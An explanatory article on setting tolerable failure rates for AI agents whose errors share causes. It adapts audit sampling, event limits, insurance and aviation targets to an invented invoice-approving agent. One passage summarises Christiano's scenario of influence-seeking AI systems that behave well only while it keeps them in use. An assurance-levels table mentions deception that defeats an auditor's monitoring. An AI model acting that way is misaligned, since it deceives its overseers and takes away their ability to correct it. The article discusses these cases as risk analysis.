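# Setting tolerable failure rates for AI systems whose rare errors are correlated

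## How auditors set a tolerable error rate, and where independence enters

A tolerable failure rate is the highest failure rate at which someone will still rely on a system. Financial auditors have worked with such rates for decades. They seldom have time to examine every transaction a company makes, so they examine a sample, count the errors and decide whether they can rely on the rest. People who build, buy or regulate AI systems now have much the same job. They have to decide how often a system that makes millions of small decisions may be wrong, and judge from a limited number of tests whether it keeps to that limit.

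Auditing is an obvious place to look for a way to set a tolerable error rate, but its usual arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. An AI system's errors often share a cause, such as an unfamiliar kind of input or a faulty update, and then many of them occur together. Such errors are correlated, meaning that when one occurs, others are more likely.

In an invented case, an AI agent approves 1,000,000 invoices a day for a large company. A failure is a wrongful payment, which happens when the agent approves an invoice the company should not pay. The owner accepts an average of 1 wrongful payment per 10,000 invoices, or 100 a day, and can recover from at most 1,000 in a day. Audit sampling deals with the average rate.

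### Materiality, tolerable rates and two kinds of risk

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Its standard AS 2105 starts from materiality, the size at which an error would change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. The standard uses the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly altering the total mix of information. A $5 million overstatement of profit is material at a company that earns $20 million but may be trivial at one that earns $20 billion. The auditor must set materiality as a specific amount before planning any tests, and set a lower amount for accounts where a smaller error would sway an investor.

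Tolerable misstatement is the largest monetary error the auditor will accept in a single account. It has to be smaller than materiality, because errors in several accounts add up and the auditor will miss some of them. If a $5 million error is material for the company as a whole, the auditor might accept an error of no more than $1 million in payments to suppliers. The PCAOB also expects the auditor to consider the nature and cause of errors from earlier years, and to revisit the amounts when circumstances change.

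Auditors set a tolerable rate for things they count rather than add up in dollars. The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, applies this rate to controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors. Each departure from a control is a deviation, and the tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. For example, an auditor might rely on a rule that managers sign every invoice as long as they skip no more than 5% of them.

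Sampling risk is the chance that a properly drawn sample leads to a different conclusion than testing the whole population would. For example, all 60 invoices in a sample may carry a signature although 6% of the year's invoices lack one. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can mislead an auditor, and it remains even if the auditor checks every item. The PCAOB's example is an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books, which cannot reveal unrecorded debts. (An amended version of the paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on December 15, 2026.) For the invoice agent, a reviewer who cannot recognise a forged invoice will pass it however large the sample is.

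The board says that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That seems optimistic for AI systems, because reviewers sometimes find their output hard to grade, and a larger sample does not make up for wrong grades.

### A test of a control, step by step

The auditor first chooses the tolerable rate. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it, and 10% or more when the auditor plans to rely on it less or has other evidence, such as interviews or direct observation. These rates are less lax than they may look, because a payment without a signature deviates from the control but may still be correct. A 5% deviation rate therefore normally produces a lower rate of errors in the accounts.

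The auditor next decides what risk of being wrong to accept. Auditors worry most about trusting a control that works less well than the sample suggests, and the PCAOB mentions a risk of 5% to 10% for those who prefer to quantify it. The opposite error, distrusting a sound control, mostly wastes time, because the auditor responds with further tests and usually reaches the right answer.

The auditor then draws a sample that should represent the population. Every item needs a chance of being selected, and the items should ideally come from the whole period under audit. According to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), an auditor can project the results only to the population the sample came from, a restriction that matters a good deal for AI. Someone who wants to know whether a company billed all its shipments must sample shipments,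 because a sample of bills, however large, contains no unbilled shipments.

The auditor then counts the deviations, ordinarily including any item that can't be examined, for instance because the document is lost. The sample's deviation rate is the best estimate of the population's. Last, the auditor asks what each deviation was and why it happened. A missing signature can result from carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or deliberate wrongdoing, and deliberate wrongdoing calls for a wider inquiry. The count gives every deviation equal weight, so this is the only step at which an auditor would notice that five deviations had one cause.

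In an example from the PCAOB, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor examines 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, they may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If they find two or more, they may conclude that the risk is too high.

The arithmetic behind the clean result is short. Suppose the true deviation rate is exactly 5%. Each item drawn then has a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 60 are clean is

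0.95^60 = 0.046.

A control at the limit would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time, and a worse control even less often. This requires a sample of at least 59.

The PCAOB's example leaves the treatment of a single deviation to judgment. The AICPA's tables are stricter, and by their figures alone one deviation is already too many. At a 5% risk, they give an upper limit for the population's deviation rate of 4.9% after no deviations in 60 items, 7.7% after one and 10.2% after two.

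Large audit firms work with similar figures. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the national offices of the Big 4 and two other international firms. Five of the six gave numbers for tests of controls. They mostly wanted 90% to 95% confidence (one went as low as 60% in some audits), planned for no deviations and set tolerable rates between 5% and 10%. The researchers calculated sample sizes of 22 to 59 items from these inputs.

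The firms differed on what to do after finding a deviation. Two would let the auditor double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations turned up. If deviations are independent, this adds little risk. With an initial sample of 59 items and a 5% tolerable rate, allowing a second sample after one deviation raises the chance of accepting a control whose true deviation rate is 5% from 4.8% to about 5.6%. A respondent at another firm said that auditors there typically do not extend the sample, because "it is likely that we will continue to discover deviations". An auditor would reason this way if they took a deviation as a sign that some cause was still at work.

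### The zero-failure rule

The same reasoning works for any limit. Let p be the tolerable rate, n the number of items tested and α the accepted risk. If each item fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean items in a row is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants that chance to be no greater than α:

(1 − p)^n ≤ α, and so n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3.0. At 95% confidence, the sample therefore needs about 3/p clean items. Equivalently, n clean items support an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate. Sixty clean items give 3/60, which is the PCAOB's 5%.

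For the invoice agent, p is 0.0001, and the rule requires 29,956 clean invoices. A conventional audit sample of 60 is too small, because 60 clean invoices would rule out only rates above 4.9%, or about 49,000 wrongful payments a day, when the owner accepts 100. An agent that made 1 wrongful payment in 1,000, ten times the limit, would show no failures in 94% of such samples.

The 5% risk is the chance that an agent exactly at the limit passes the test. It is not the chance that an agent that has passed is over the limit, which also depends on how likely it seemed before the test that the agent was over the limit.

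A zero-failure requirement also rejects many good systems. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the owner's limit, would still fail at least once in 78% of tests of this size. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the figure is 26%. An owner who expects an occasional failure can test more invoices, as auditors do when they expect a few deviations. At most one failure in about 47,400 invoices supports the same limit at the same confidence.

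### How much failure, and how sure

The rule contains two separate choices. The tolerable rate p is how much failure the owner will accept, and the accepted risk α reflects how sure the auditor wants to be that the system stays within that rate. People often confuse the two, as when someone calls a system "99% safe" without saying whether 99% describes its record or the confidence in a test. Lowering p and lowering α also require very different amounts of testing.

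| Tolerable rate | Clean items needed at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more items, while making the limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many. An owner who cannot test enough invoices to meet a strict limit gains little by lowering the confidence level, since even 90% requires more than 23,000 clean invoices.

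The figures that audit firms use can't simply be applied to AI. The PCAOB cautions that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many related tests and sources of evidence (some auditors combine the risks in a formula called the audit risk model). For the same reason, audit figures may not suit an AI system that has less evidence behind it. A 5% tolerable rate is defensible for a signature rule when there are other checks as well. But the invoice agent's failures are the wrongful payments themselves, and a sample of its decisions may be the owner's only evidence.

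Confidence in an audit also depends on things α does not measure. In many industries, reviewers offer either limited or reasonable assurance. Limited assurance means roughly that they did a modest amount of work and found nothing alarming, while reasonable assurance implies considerably more confidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea to companies that build the most capable AI systems. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor can see and how much they have to take on trust.

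| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests from outside, some internal documents | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems; abilities that only expert probing brings out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, records and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
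| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

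Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

None of the levels specifies a failure rate. An auditor could in principle give high assurance that the invoice agent makes 1 wrongful payment in 100, or limited assurance that it makes 1 in a million. The levels mostly concern nonsampling risk: whether the auditor tested the system the company really runs, and whether the company told the truth about it. A bigger sample does not reduce this risk. If the agent's developer picks the invoices and reports the outcomes, the auditor relies on the developer's word as much with 3,000,000 clean results as with 30,000.

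### What the arithmetic assumes

The zero-failure rule is valid only if four conditions hold. First, the auditor can recognise a failure. Second, the sample comes from the same population as the decisions the owner cares about. Third, the failure rate does not change between the test and the period of reliance. Fourth, the outcomes are independent, meaning that once the auditor knows the overall rate, the outcome of one tested item gives no information about the next.

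In a conventional audit, independence comes from drawing the sample at random. Suppose a careless clerk made all of a year's deviations in one week, so that they are highly correlated. If 5% of the year's vouchers are bad, an auditor who draws 60 at random from the whole year still has a 5% chance of hitting a bad one at each draw, and the chance of finding none is still 0.95^60. The clustering would matter only if the auditor took whole batches. The AICPA counts all the vouchers from three chosen days as a sample of three, and regards so few blocks as generally inadequate. The invoice agent processes the required 29,956 invoices in about 43 minutes, so a sample taken from one busy morning would be large enough but would have very little variety.

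Before an AI system is released, testers cannot draw a random sample of the cases it will handle, because those cases, such as the invoices the agent will handle next month, do not exist yet. Testers instead assemble cases from old records, templates and guesses about what will come. They then have to assume that failures will be as frequent and as scattered in use as they were in the test. AI systems break that assumption in at least three ways.

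One weakness can cause errors on many inputs. If the agent misreads one supplier's invoice layout, it will tend to misread every invoice in that layout. If the layout alone determines whether the agent gets an invoice right, a test of 30,000 invoices in 300 layouts contains about 300 independent trials. The upper limit it supports on the error rate is then near 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

All copies of the agent share a model, so they can all have the same misunderstanding on the same day. In a company with a hundred clerks, each with their own habits, one clerk's misunderstanding affects about 1% of the invoices. Conventional software also repeats its errors in every copy, and Christensen and colleagues found that audit firms sample automated controls less often than manual ones. That is reasonable for a program that applies one fixed rule, since a few well-chosen cases and proof that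 nobody has altered the program can be enough to test it. An AI agent's results vary from invoice to invoice as a clerk's do, yet one update can change them all at once. Brundage and colleagues point out that even modest changes around an unaltered model, such as a looser filter threshold or a new tool, can alter the likelihood of harmful failures, and that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. The AICPA's advice for a company that replaces a control in the middle of the year also applies to an agent that changes. The auditor has to decide whether one sample can cover both versions or each needs its own.

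Ordinary mistakes are not aimed at the agent's weak points, but a fraudster looks for them, and a random sample of past invoices may not include a trick that nobody had tried yet. Once a certain wording on a forged invoice gets a payment through, the fraudster can send it ten thousand times. The agent's failure rate on that wording may be close to 100%, even though its failure rate in the test was zero, and the fraudster decides how many such invoices arrive in a day.

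## Setting the limit from the worst event that can be borne

The invoice agent's owner allows an average of 1 wrongful payment in 10,000 invoices and a maximum of 1,000 wrongful payments in a day. If failures were independent, an agent that met the first limit would also meet the second. When failures share causes, an agent can stay within the average for years and then do more damage in a day than the owner can repair.

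### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the owner is choosing between two agents. The steady agent fails on each invoice with a probability of 1 in 10,000, independently of every other invoice. Over 1,000,000 invoices it makes 100 wrongful payments a day on average, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 10.

Nearly every day therefore has between 70 and 130 wrongful payments. A day with more than 1,000 would be 90 standard deviations above the average, so the owner can ignore that possibility.

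The uneven agent does better on most days. It fails on 1 invoice in 20,000, or about 50 a day. But on one day in 1,000 something affects every copy of it at once, such as a faulty update, and it gets 5% of that day's invoices wrong. That makes 50,000 wrongful payments. Its average is

0.999 × 50 + 0.001 × 50,000 ≈ 100 a day.

Both agents meet the average limit, but on a bad day, about once every 2.7 years, the uneven one makes 50 times as many wrongful payments as the owner can recover from. The owner may not discover this for some time, because the chance of a whole year without a bad day is 0.999^365, or 69%, and in such a year the uneven agent makes half as many wrongful payments as the steady one.

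The average failure rate is misleading here because the harm does not grow in proportion to the number of failures. Say that staff can reverse up to 1,000 wrongful payments a day at a cost of $10 each, and that the company loses the full $200 on every payment beyond that. The steady agent then costs $1,000 a day. The uneven agent costs $500 on an ordinary day and $9.81 million on a bad one, which averages about $10,300 a day, or ten times the steady agent's cost at the same failure rate. An average rate would be enough if each failure cost the same whenever it happened and the owner could absorb the swings in daily cost.

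*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that place orders, route vehicles or balance power grids. It argues that expected performance is a weak guide in high-stakes settings, because rare conditions in which many things go wrong together can account for most of the losses. The article is conceptual and does not measure that share. One example is a Waymo recall, which a US regulator disclosed in December 2025, over a software fault that could make driverless cars pass stopped school buses. A car seldom meets a stopped school bus, so the fault would barely change average performance per mile, but it could affect every car that ran the software.

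### Adding an event limit

An event is all the failures that follow from one cause within a stated period. An event limit gives the most failures the owner will allow in one event, and how often an event may exceed that number. The owner's 1,000 a day supplies the first part. For the second, suppose the owner would accept a worse day once in 100 years. On any given day, the requirement is then

P(more than 1,000 wrongful payments) ≤ 1/36,500.

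In operations research, the field Dai and colleagues work in, a requirement of this form is a chance constraint.

One way to bring the uneven agent within the limit is to lower its failure rate on bad days. A rate of 0.1% is slightly too high, because it would produce an average of 1,000 wrongful payments per bad day and more than that on about half of them. A rate of 0.09% is low enough. If failures within a bad day are otherwise independent, the count would exceed 1,000 on fewer than 1 in 1,000 bad days.

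The owner could instead try to make bad days rarer. They would have to come once in 36,500 days instead of once in 1,000, and each one would still cause 50,000 wrongful payments.

Tightening the limit on the average is a poor substitute for either. An agent that never failed on ordinary days but still had its bad days would average 50 wrongful payments a day, so it would pass an average limit twice as strict as the owner's. To restrict days with 50,000 wrongful payments to one a century using only the average, the owner would have to set the limit at about 1.4 a day, or 1 in 730,000 invoices. That would exclude the steady agent, which never causes any trouble.

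Making bad days milder is usually more practical than making them rarer. An owner can work out how many invoices a faulty update would reach, but cannot confirm in any useful length of time that an event happens only once a century. The size of an event also depends on how long it lasts. At a 5% failure rate, the agent makes its 1,000th wrongful payment after about 29 minutes, so capping what it may approve before someone checks would limit the damage.

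Defining an event takes care, as insurers have long known. Contracts that protect insurers against natural catastrophes often include an "hours clause", which counts losses from one windstorm within, for example, 72 hours as a single event. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought in court over whether the two plane crashes were one event or two, with cover of about $3.5 billion per event.

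For the invoice agent, the limit should cover a period as long as recovery takes. If a faulty update causes 900 wrongful payments a day for a week, no single day exceeds the daily limit, but the total is 6,300. That is tolerable if staff clear each day's errors the same day; otherwise, the owner also needs a weekly limit. Ordinary failures take staff time too, so if there are steadily 100 a day, the owner can tolerate an event of only about 900.

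### Materiality by event

One wrongful payment of $200 is immaterial to a company that handles a million invoices a day, and so are 50 unrelated ones. But 50,000 from a single cause come to $10 million, and an investor might worry even more about the company's failure to control its payments that day than about the money. Failures that are immaterial individually can be material when they share a cause, so anyone judging materiality should group failures by cause and compare each group's total with the limit.

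An auditor looks into causes after finding deviations. The owner of an AI agent has reason to do so beforehand, by listing what many invoices have in common and estimating how many wrongful payments each shared feature could cause before someone stopped them. That number depends on how many invoices share the feature and how often the agent fails on them. A supplier's layout that appears on 300 invoices a day cannot break the owner's limit even if the agent gets every one of them wrong. A layout on 5,000 invoices breaks the limit if the agent fails on more than 20% of them. A model update affects all 1,000,000 invoices, so it breaks the limit at any failure rate above 0.1%.

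| Shared cause | Invoices it reaches in a day | Failure rate at which it produces 1,000 wrongful payments |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of a small supplier | 300 | Cannot reach 1,000 |
| Layout of a large supplier | 5,000 | 20% |
| Fault in one regional database | 100,000 | 1% |
| Model update | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

This grouping changes where the owner should spend effort. A slight weakness that every invoice can trigger may matter more than a layout that the agent misreads half the time, even though the layout problem looks more alarming in a test report.

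The right group may also extend beyond one company. If 50 companies use the same agent and one update causes 800 wrongful payments at each, every company is within the limit, but the 40,000 payments may overwhelm the banks that have to reverse them. None of the companies would see this from their own records, so the vendor or a regulator would have to set a limit for all of them together.

### Events that nobody can undo

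A limit of once in 100 years makes sense for a loss that the owner survives. For an irreversible loss, the relevant figure is the chance that it ever happens. At 1% a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The limit for irreversible losses should therefore cover the whole time the system will be in use. It should also be separate from the other limits, because no reduction in ordinary failures makes up for an irreversible loss.

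The 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes an event of this kind. In his account, people hand over more and more work to AI systems, some of which have come to seek influence but behave well while that keeps them in use. Eventually the world depends on AI systems so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many of them fail together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave well, since they may expect to hold more power after a collapse than before it. Christiano thinks the failure would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong, conditions would become more unusual for the others, and more of them would fail in turn.

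Christiano gives no frequency for such an event, and the account relies on the disputed premise that training can produce systems that seek influence. But one part of it holds without that premise: the largest event people can recover from shrinks as they hand over more work. The invoice owner can deal with 1,000 wrongful payments a day because some staff still know how to check an invoice by hand. If the owner lets those staff go because the agent rarely fails, 1,000 may become too many.

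The cause of an event can also make recovery harder. A cyberattack that confuses the agent may lock staff out of the records they need to reverse its payments. An owner who measures recovery capacity under normal conditions will probably set the event limit too high.

### How other fields describe correlated losses

Safety engineers plot the frequency of accidents against their size. On such a curve, F(N) is the number of events per year that harm N or more people. The area under the curve is the average number of people harmed per year, so anyone who reports only the average throws away the shape. Regulators often draw a line that the curve must stay below, of the form

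F(N) ≤ C / N^a.

C sets how strict the line is overall, and a sets how much rarer a larger event must be. An event ten times as large must be ten times as rare if a = 1 and a hundred times as rare if a = 2. Dutch authorities have used a = 2 for accidents at chemical plants, and allow ten or more deaths no more than once in 100,000 years.

If the invoice owner allows 1,000 wrongful payments once in 100 years, the limit for 50,000 wrongful payments is once in 5,000 years when a = 1 and once in 250,000 years when a = 2. The uneven agent far exceeds both limits.

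Such a line depends on whose events it covers. If ten companies each have one event a century with 1,000 wrongful payments, and the causes are separate, together they will have one about every ten years. If all ten use the same model, the events may coincide, and the companies would then have one event a century with 10,000 wrongful payments.

Banks and investors use two measures of large losses. Value at risk is the loss that a firm will not exceed with a given probability. At the 99% level, it is the smallest number x for which the loss is x or less on at least 99% of days. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the remaining days, here the worst 1%:

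ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

| Daily wrongful payments | Steady agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | about 1,580 |
| Value at risk, 99% | about 124 | under 70 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | about 128 | about 5,060 |
| Value at risk, 99.95% | about 135 | about 50,000 |

At the 99% level, value at risk makes the uneven agent look safer than the other, because its bad days are rarer than 1 in 100 and the measure leaves them out. Expected shortfall includes them. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules for trading losses mainly because value at risk does not reflect the size of the worst losses. But an expected shortfall of 5,060 averages many harmless days with a few ruinous ones. For an owner whose capacity is 1,000, the probability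 of exceeding that capacity is more useful.

Lenders also have a formula for correlated defaults. In the model behind it, every borrower has a hidden score that combines a factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy, with luck of their own:

score = √ρ × shared factor + √(1 − ρ) × individual luck.

Both components follow a standard normal distribution. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold that the lender chooses so that the average default rate is p. The quantity ρ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much the shared factor matters. It describes the hidden scores, so it differs from the correlation between defaults.

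For any given state of the economy, defaults in this model are independent. In a very large portfolio, individual luck averages out and the default rate depends on the shared factor alone. With a shared factor so bad that only a fraction 1 − α of years are worse, the default rate is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ · Φ⁻¹(α)) / √(1 − ρ)).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If p = 0.1%, ρ = 0.2 and α = 99.9%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is −3.09, Φ⁻¹(α) is 3.09 and √0.2 is 0.447, so the numerator is −1.71. Dividing by √0.8 gives −1.91, and Φ(−1.91) is about 2.8%. In the worst year in 1,000, the default rate is about 28 times the average.

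With invoices in place of borrowers and the day's conditions in place of the economy, the formula shows how much a little correlation matters. These are the results for an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000:

| ρ | Wrongful payments on the worst day in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.05 | about 950 |
| 0.1 | about 1,900 |
| 0.2 | about 4,500 |
| 0.4 | about 11,400 |

The owner stays within 1,000 only if ρ is about 0.05 or lower. At ρ = 0.2, the average would have to fall to about 17 wrongful payments a day.

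The correlation ρ is hard to estimate because its effects appear mainly on bad days, which are rare. Bank regulators instead prescribe a value, between 0.12 and 0.24 for most loans to companies. They could draw on long records of defaults, but a new AI agent has no such record.

The bell curve is a further problem, because it makes extreme values of the shared factor very rare. With an average of 1 in 10,000 and ρ = 0.2, the formula implies a day with 5% failures about once in 11,000 years. The uneven agent has one every 2.7 years, because its shared factor works more like a switch: the update is either faulty or it isn't. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many banks and rating agencies valued mortgage securities with a related model and badly underestimated how many mortgages could default together. I​t seems best to use the formula to see how sensitive a limit is to correlation, and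 to get the limit itself from what the owner can bear. (Engineers who design backup systems use a simpler quantity, the beta factor, for the share of a component's failures that have a common cause.)

### Targets in aviation and process safety

Some industries have had numerical limits for decades. Their units differ, and a number copied without its unit means very little.

| Field | Target | Unit |
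|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft, each failure condition that could destroy the plane | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | per flight hour |
| Industrial protection system that acts on rare demands, second-highest grade | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | dangerous failures per demand |
| Industrial safety system in constant use, highest grade | 1 in 1,000,000,000 to 1 in 100,000,000 | dangerous failures per hour |
| British guidance on accidents that kill 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | per year |

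The industrial grades come from the IEC 61508 standard. If a plant needs a shutdown valve once a year and the valve fails on 1 demand in 10,000, it fails about once in 10,000 years. The invoice agent has the same failure rate per decision but fails 100 times a day. A tolerable failure rate for an AI system therefore needs to be stated with the volume of decisions, and an owner who doubles that volume should review the limit.

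The aviation target is an event limit, since it applies to a single failure that could kill everyone on board. Less severe failures have looser targets, such as 1 in 10 million flight hours for those that could seriously injure or kill a few people. European guidance explains how regulators set the strictest target. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a target of 1 in 10 million flight hours for all such faults together. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the target equally among them.

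Aviation rules also forbid designs in which a single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe. This rule helps with correlated errors because it does not require an estimate of how often the failure will occur. An equivalent rule for the invoice agent would forbid any single update that could cause more than 1,000 wrongful payments.

### What regulators and AI companies have set

Levy and Perl (2026) argue for a similar target for AI in *Bounding the Black Box*. They observe that the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Council of Europe's AI convention all call for acceptable levels of risk without giving a number. In their proposal, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations it applies to. The developer then has to show by statistical testing that an upper bound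 on the system's failure rate is no higher than δ.

Levy and Perl stress that engineers cannot derive δ. They compare it to a speed limit, which society sets in the knowledge that some people will die in accidents at legal speeds. Their worked example is a car's automatic braking system, for which they borrow the aviation figure of 1 in a billion per hour. They divide this among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

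Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | condition i) ≤ δ,

where ωᵢ is how often the car meets condition i. They acknowledge that the method still needs validation on a real deployed system. It also makes no claim about deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range.

This sum is an average, which is a problem for correlated failures because it can hide a high failure rate in a rare condition. The uneven invoice agent has an ordinary condition with weight 0.999 and failure rate 0.00005, and a bad condition with weight 0.001 and failure rate 0.05. The sum is 0.00009995, just under the owner's limit of 0.0001, so the agent would pass. An authority could keep the sum and use the same breakdown to add a ceiling for each condition, such as a failure rate of 0.1% in any condition that can affect all invoices for a day.

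Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks describing how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It looked for a risk tolerance that stated both a probability and a severity of harm, which is close to an event limit. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining one. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, and several companies measured their risk relative to that of competitors, a standard that would loosen if they all became less careful.

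The scores are based on what companies had written down by 2025, so they may miss internal limits and later revisions. Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and it is easier to show that a company exceeded a numerical limit than that it misjudged what was "severe".

### Insuring losses that arrive together

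Insurers can promise to pay large claims because most policyholders make none in a given year. If one cause can lead many policyholders to claim at once, adding customers no longer makes the insurer safer. How insurers treat AI is therefore some evidence of whether people with money at stake think such losses are bearable.

The main finding of a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen is that AI systems that seem independent can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across entire industries (University of St. Gallen, *AI Resilience*, 2026). The report distinguishes concentration from correlation (Cueto, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, 2026). Concentration means that many companies depend on one provider, model or data centre, so a single disruption stops them all. Correlation means that separate systems make similar mistakes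 because they have similar data, designs or ways of deciding, even without a common provider. Buying from two vendors reduces a company's concentration risk but may not reduce its correlation risk.

The report sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread:

| Zone | Kind of risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | Limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover |
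| 2 | Identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability |
| 4 | Systemic losses whose scale and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance |

The uneven invoice agent belongs in zone 1 if one company uses it and in zone 2 if hundreds do. The report suggests that governments may have to share the cost of especially large systemic losses, as some do for terrorism and natural catastrophes. It treats rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions as possible early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable.

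The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the report does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The report's example of a shared dependency, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, did not involve AI. Swiss Re's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) also warns about reliance on a small number of cloud and AI providers. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that the reinsurance broker finds simultaneous losses from widely used models hard to estimate with existing methods.

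In September 2026 RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, for which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read the policy documents that US insurers file with regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes three groups of insurers. Some exclude AI losses. Berkley, for instance, filed an exclusion for certain specialty policies that applies to nearly any use of AI. Others explicitly insure AI. Munich Re, for example, pays for losses when a model underperforms or produces false information. The largest group has policies that do not mention AI. Their customers may be covered, but a dispute is more likely.

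RAND also lists ways AI losses can accumulate. One attack may work against many systems, many companies may depend on the same model, and AI may strengthen ordinary cyberattacks. A single court ruling could also make a common practice unlawful everywhere at once. Insurers have little history from which to price these risks. Of 713 public incidents with generative AI in one database that RAND examined, 84% concerned misinformation and deepfakes. An insurer could learn very little from those records about how much an agent that pays invoices could lose on its worst day.

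Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that many existing liability policies already implicitly cover AI losses, and that cyber insurance also began small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the US. Companies may well be able to buy cover, but an insurer can still limit what it pays for one event, leaving the owner to bear the rest. The invoice owner should check whether the policy would treat 50,000 wrongful payments as one claim or as 50,000, since the limit and the deductible may apply to each claim.

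### Whether to publish a number

The main argument for a public number, as Stelling and colleagues point out, is that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it decides to pay for, and an unstated tolerance is hard for outsiders to examine. If the number is published, outsiders can also see when a company relaxes its standards. Levy and Perl add that fixing the number before testing gives the test a definite pass or fail, and lets the people a system affects contest the choice.

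One argument against a precise limit is that it can imply knowledge nobody has. The aviation target rests on a rounded accident rate and an arbitrary count of failure conditions, although decades of flying also support it. Levy and Perl concede that AI has no such record in many of its new uses. They also warn that if the range of conditions were badly chosen, the certificate would cover the wrong thing. A developer who must meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 can do so by defining the conditions narrowly, and a reader who sees only the number will not know. People may also treat the limit as an allowance and stop improving a system once it passes.

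These objections apply mostly to frequencies. The owner's figure of 1,000 wrongful payments a day comes from the number of staff and the time each reversal takes, and an outsider can check both. The "once in 100 years" figure has much weaker support, and the owner should publish it only with the reasoning behind it. Without good evidence for any frequency, the owner can still commit that no single cause will produce more than 1,000 wrongful payments before the agent stops. An auditor can test that by deliberately introducing a fault and counting the wrongful payments.

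## Measuring how failures cluster and choosing a sample size

A test of 30,000 invoices in 300 layouts can be equivalent to anywhere from 300 to 30,000 independent trials, depending on how much the layout affects whether the system fails. Most real tests fall in between. To find out where, the owner has to group the test cases by what might make them fail together, measure how similar the outcomes are within each group, and convert that into a sample size.

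### Grouping the test cases

| Grouping | Example of a shared cause |
|---|---|
| Template | The agent reads the order date as the due date in one layout |
| Source | One supplier bills in a currency that the agent converts wrongly |
| Topic | The agent misunderstands the rules for construction contracts |
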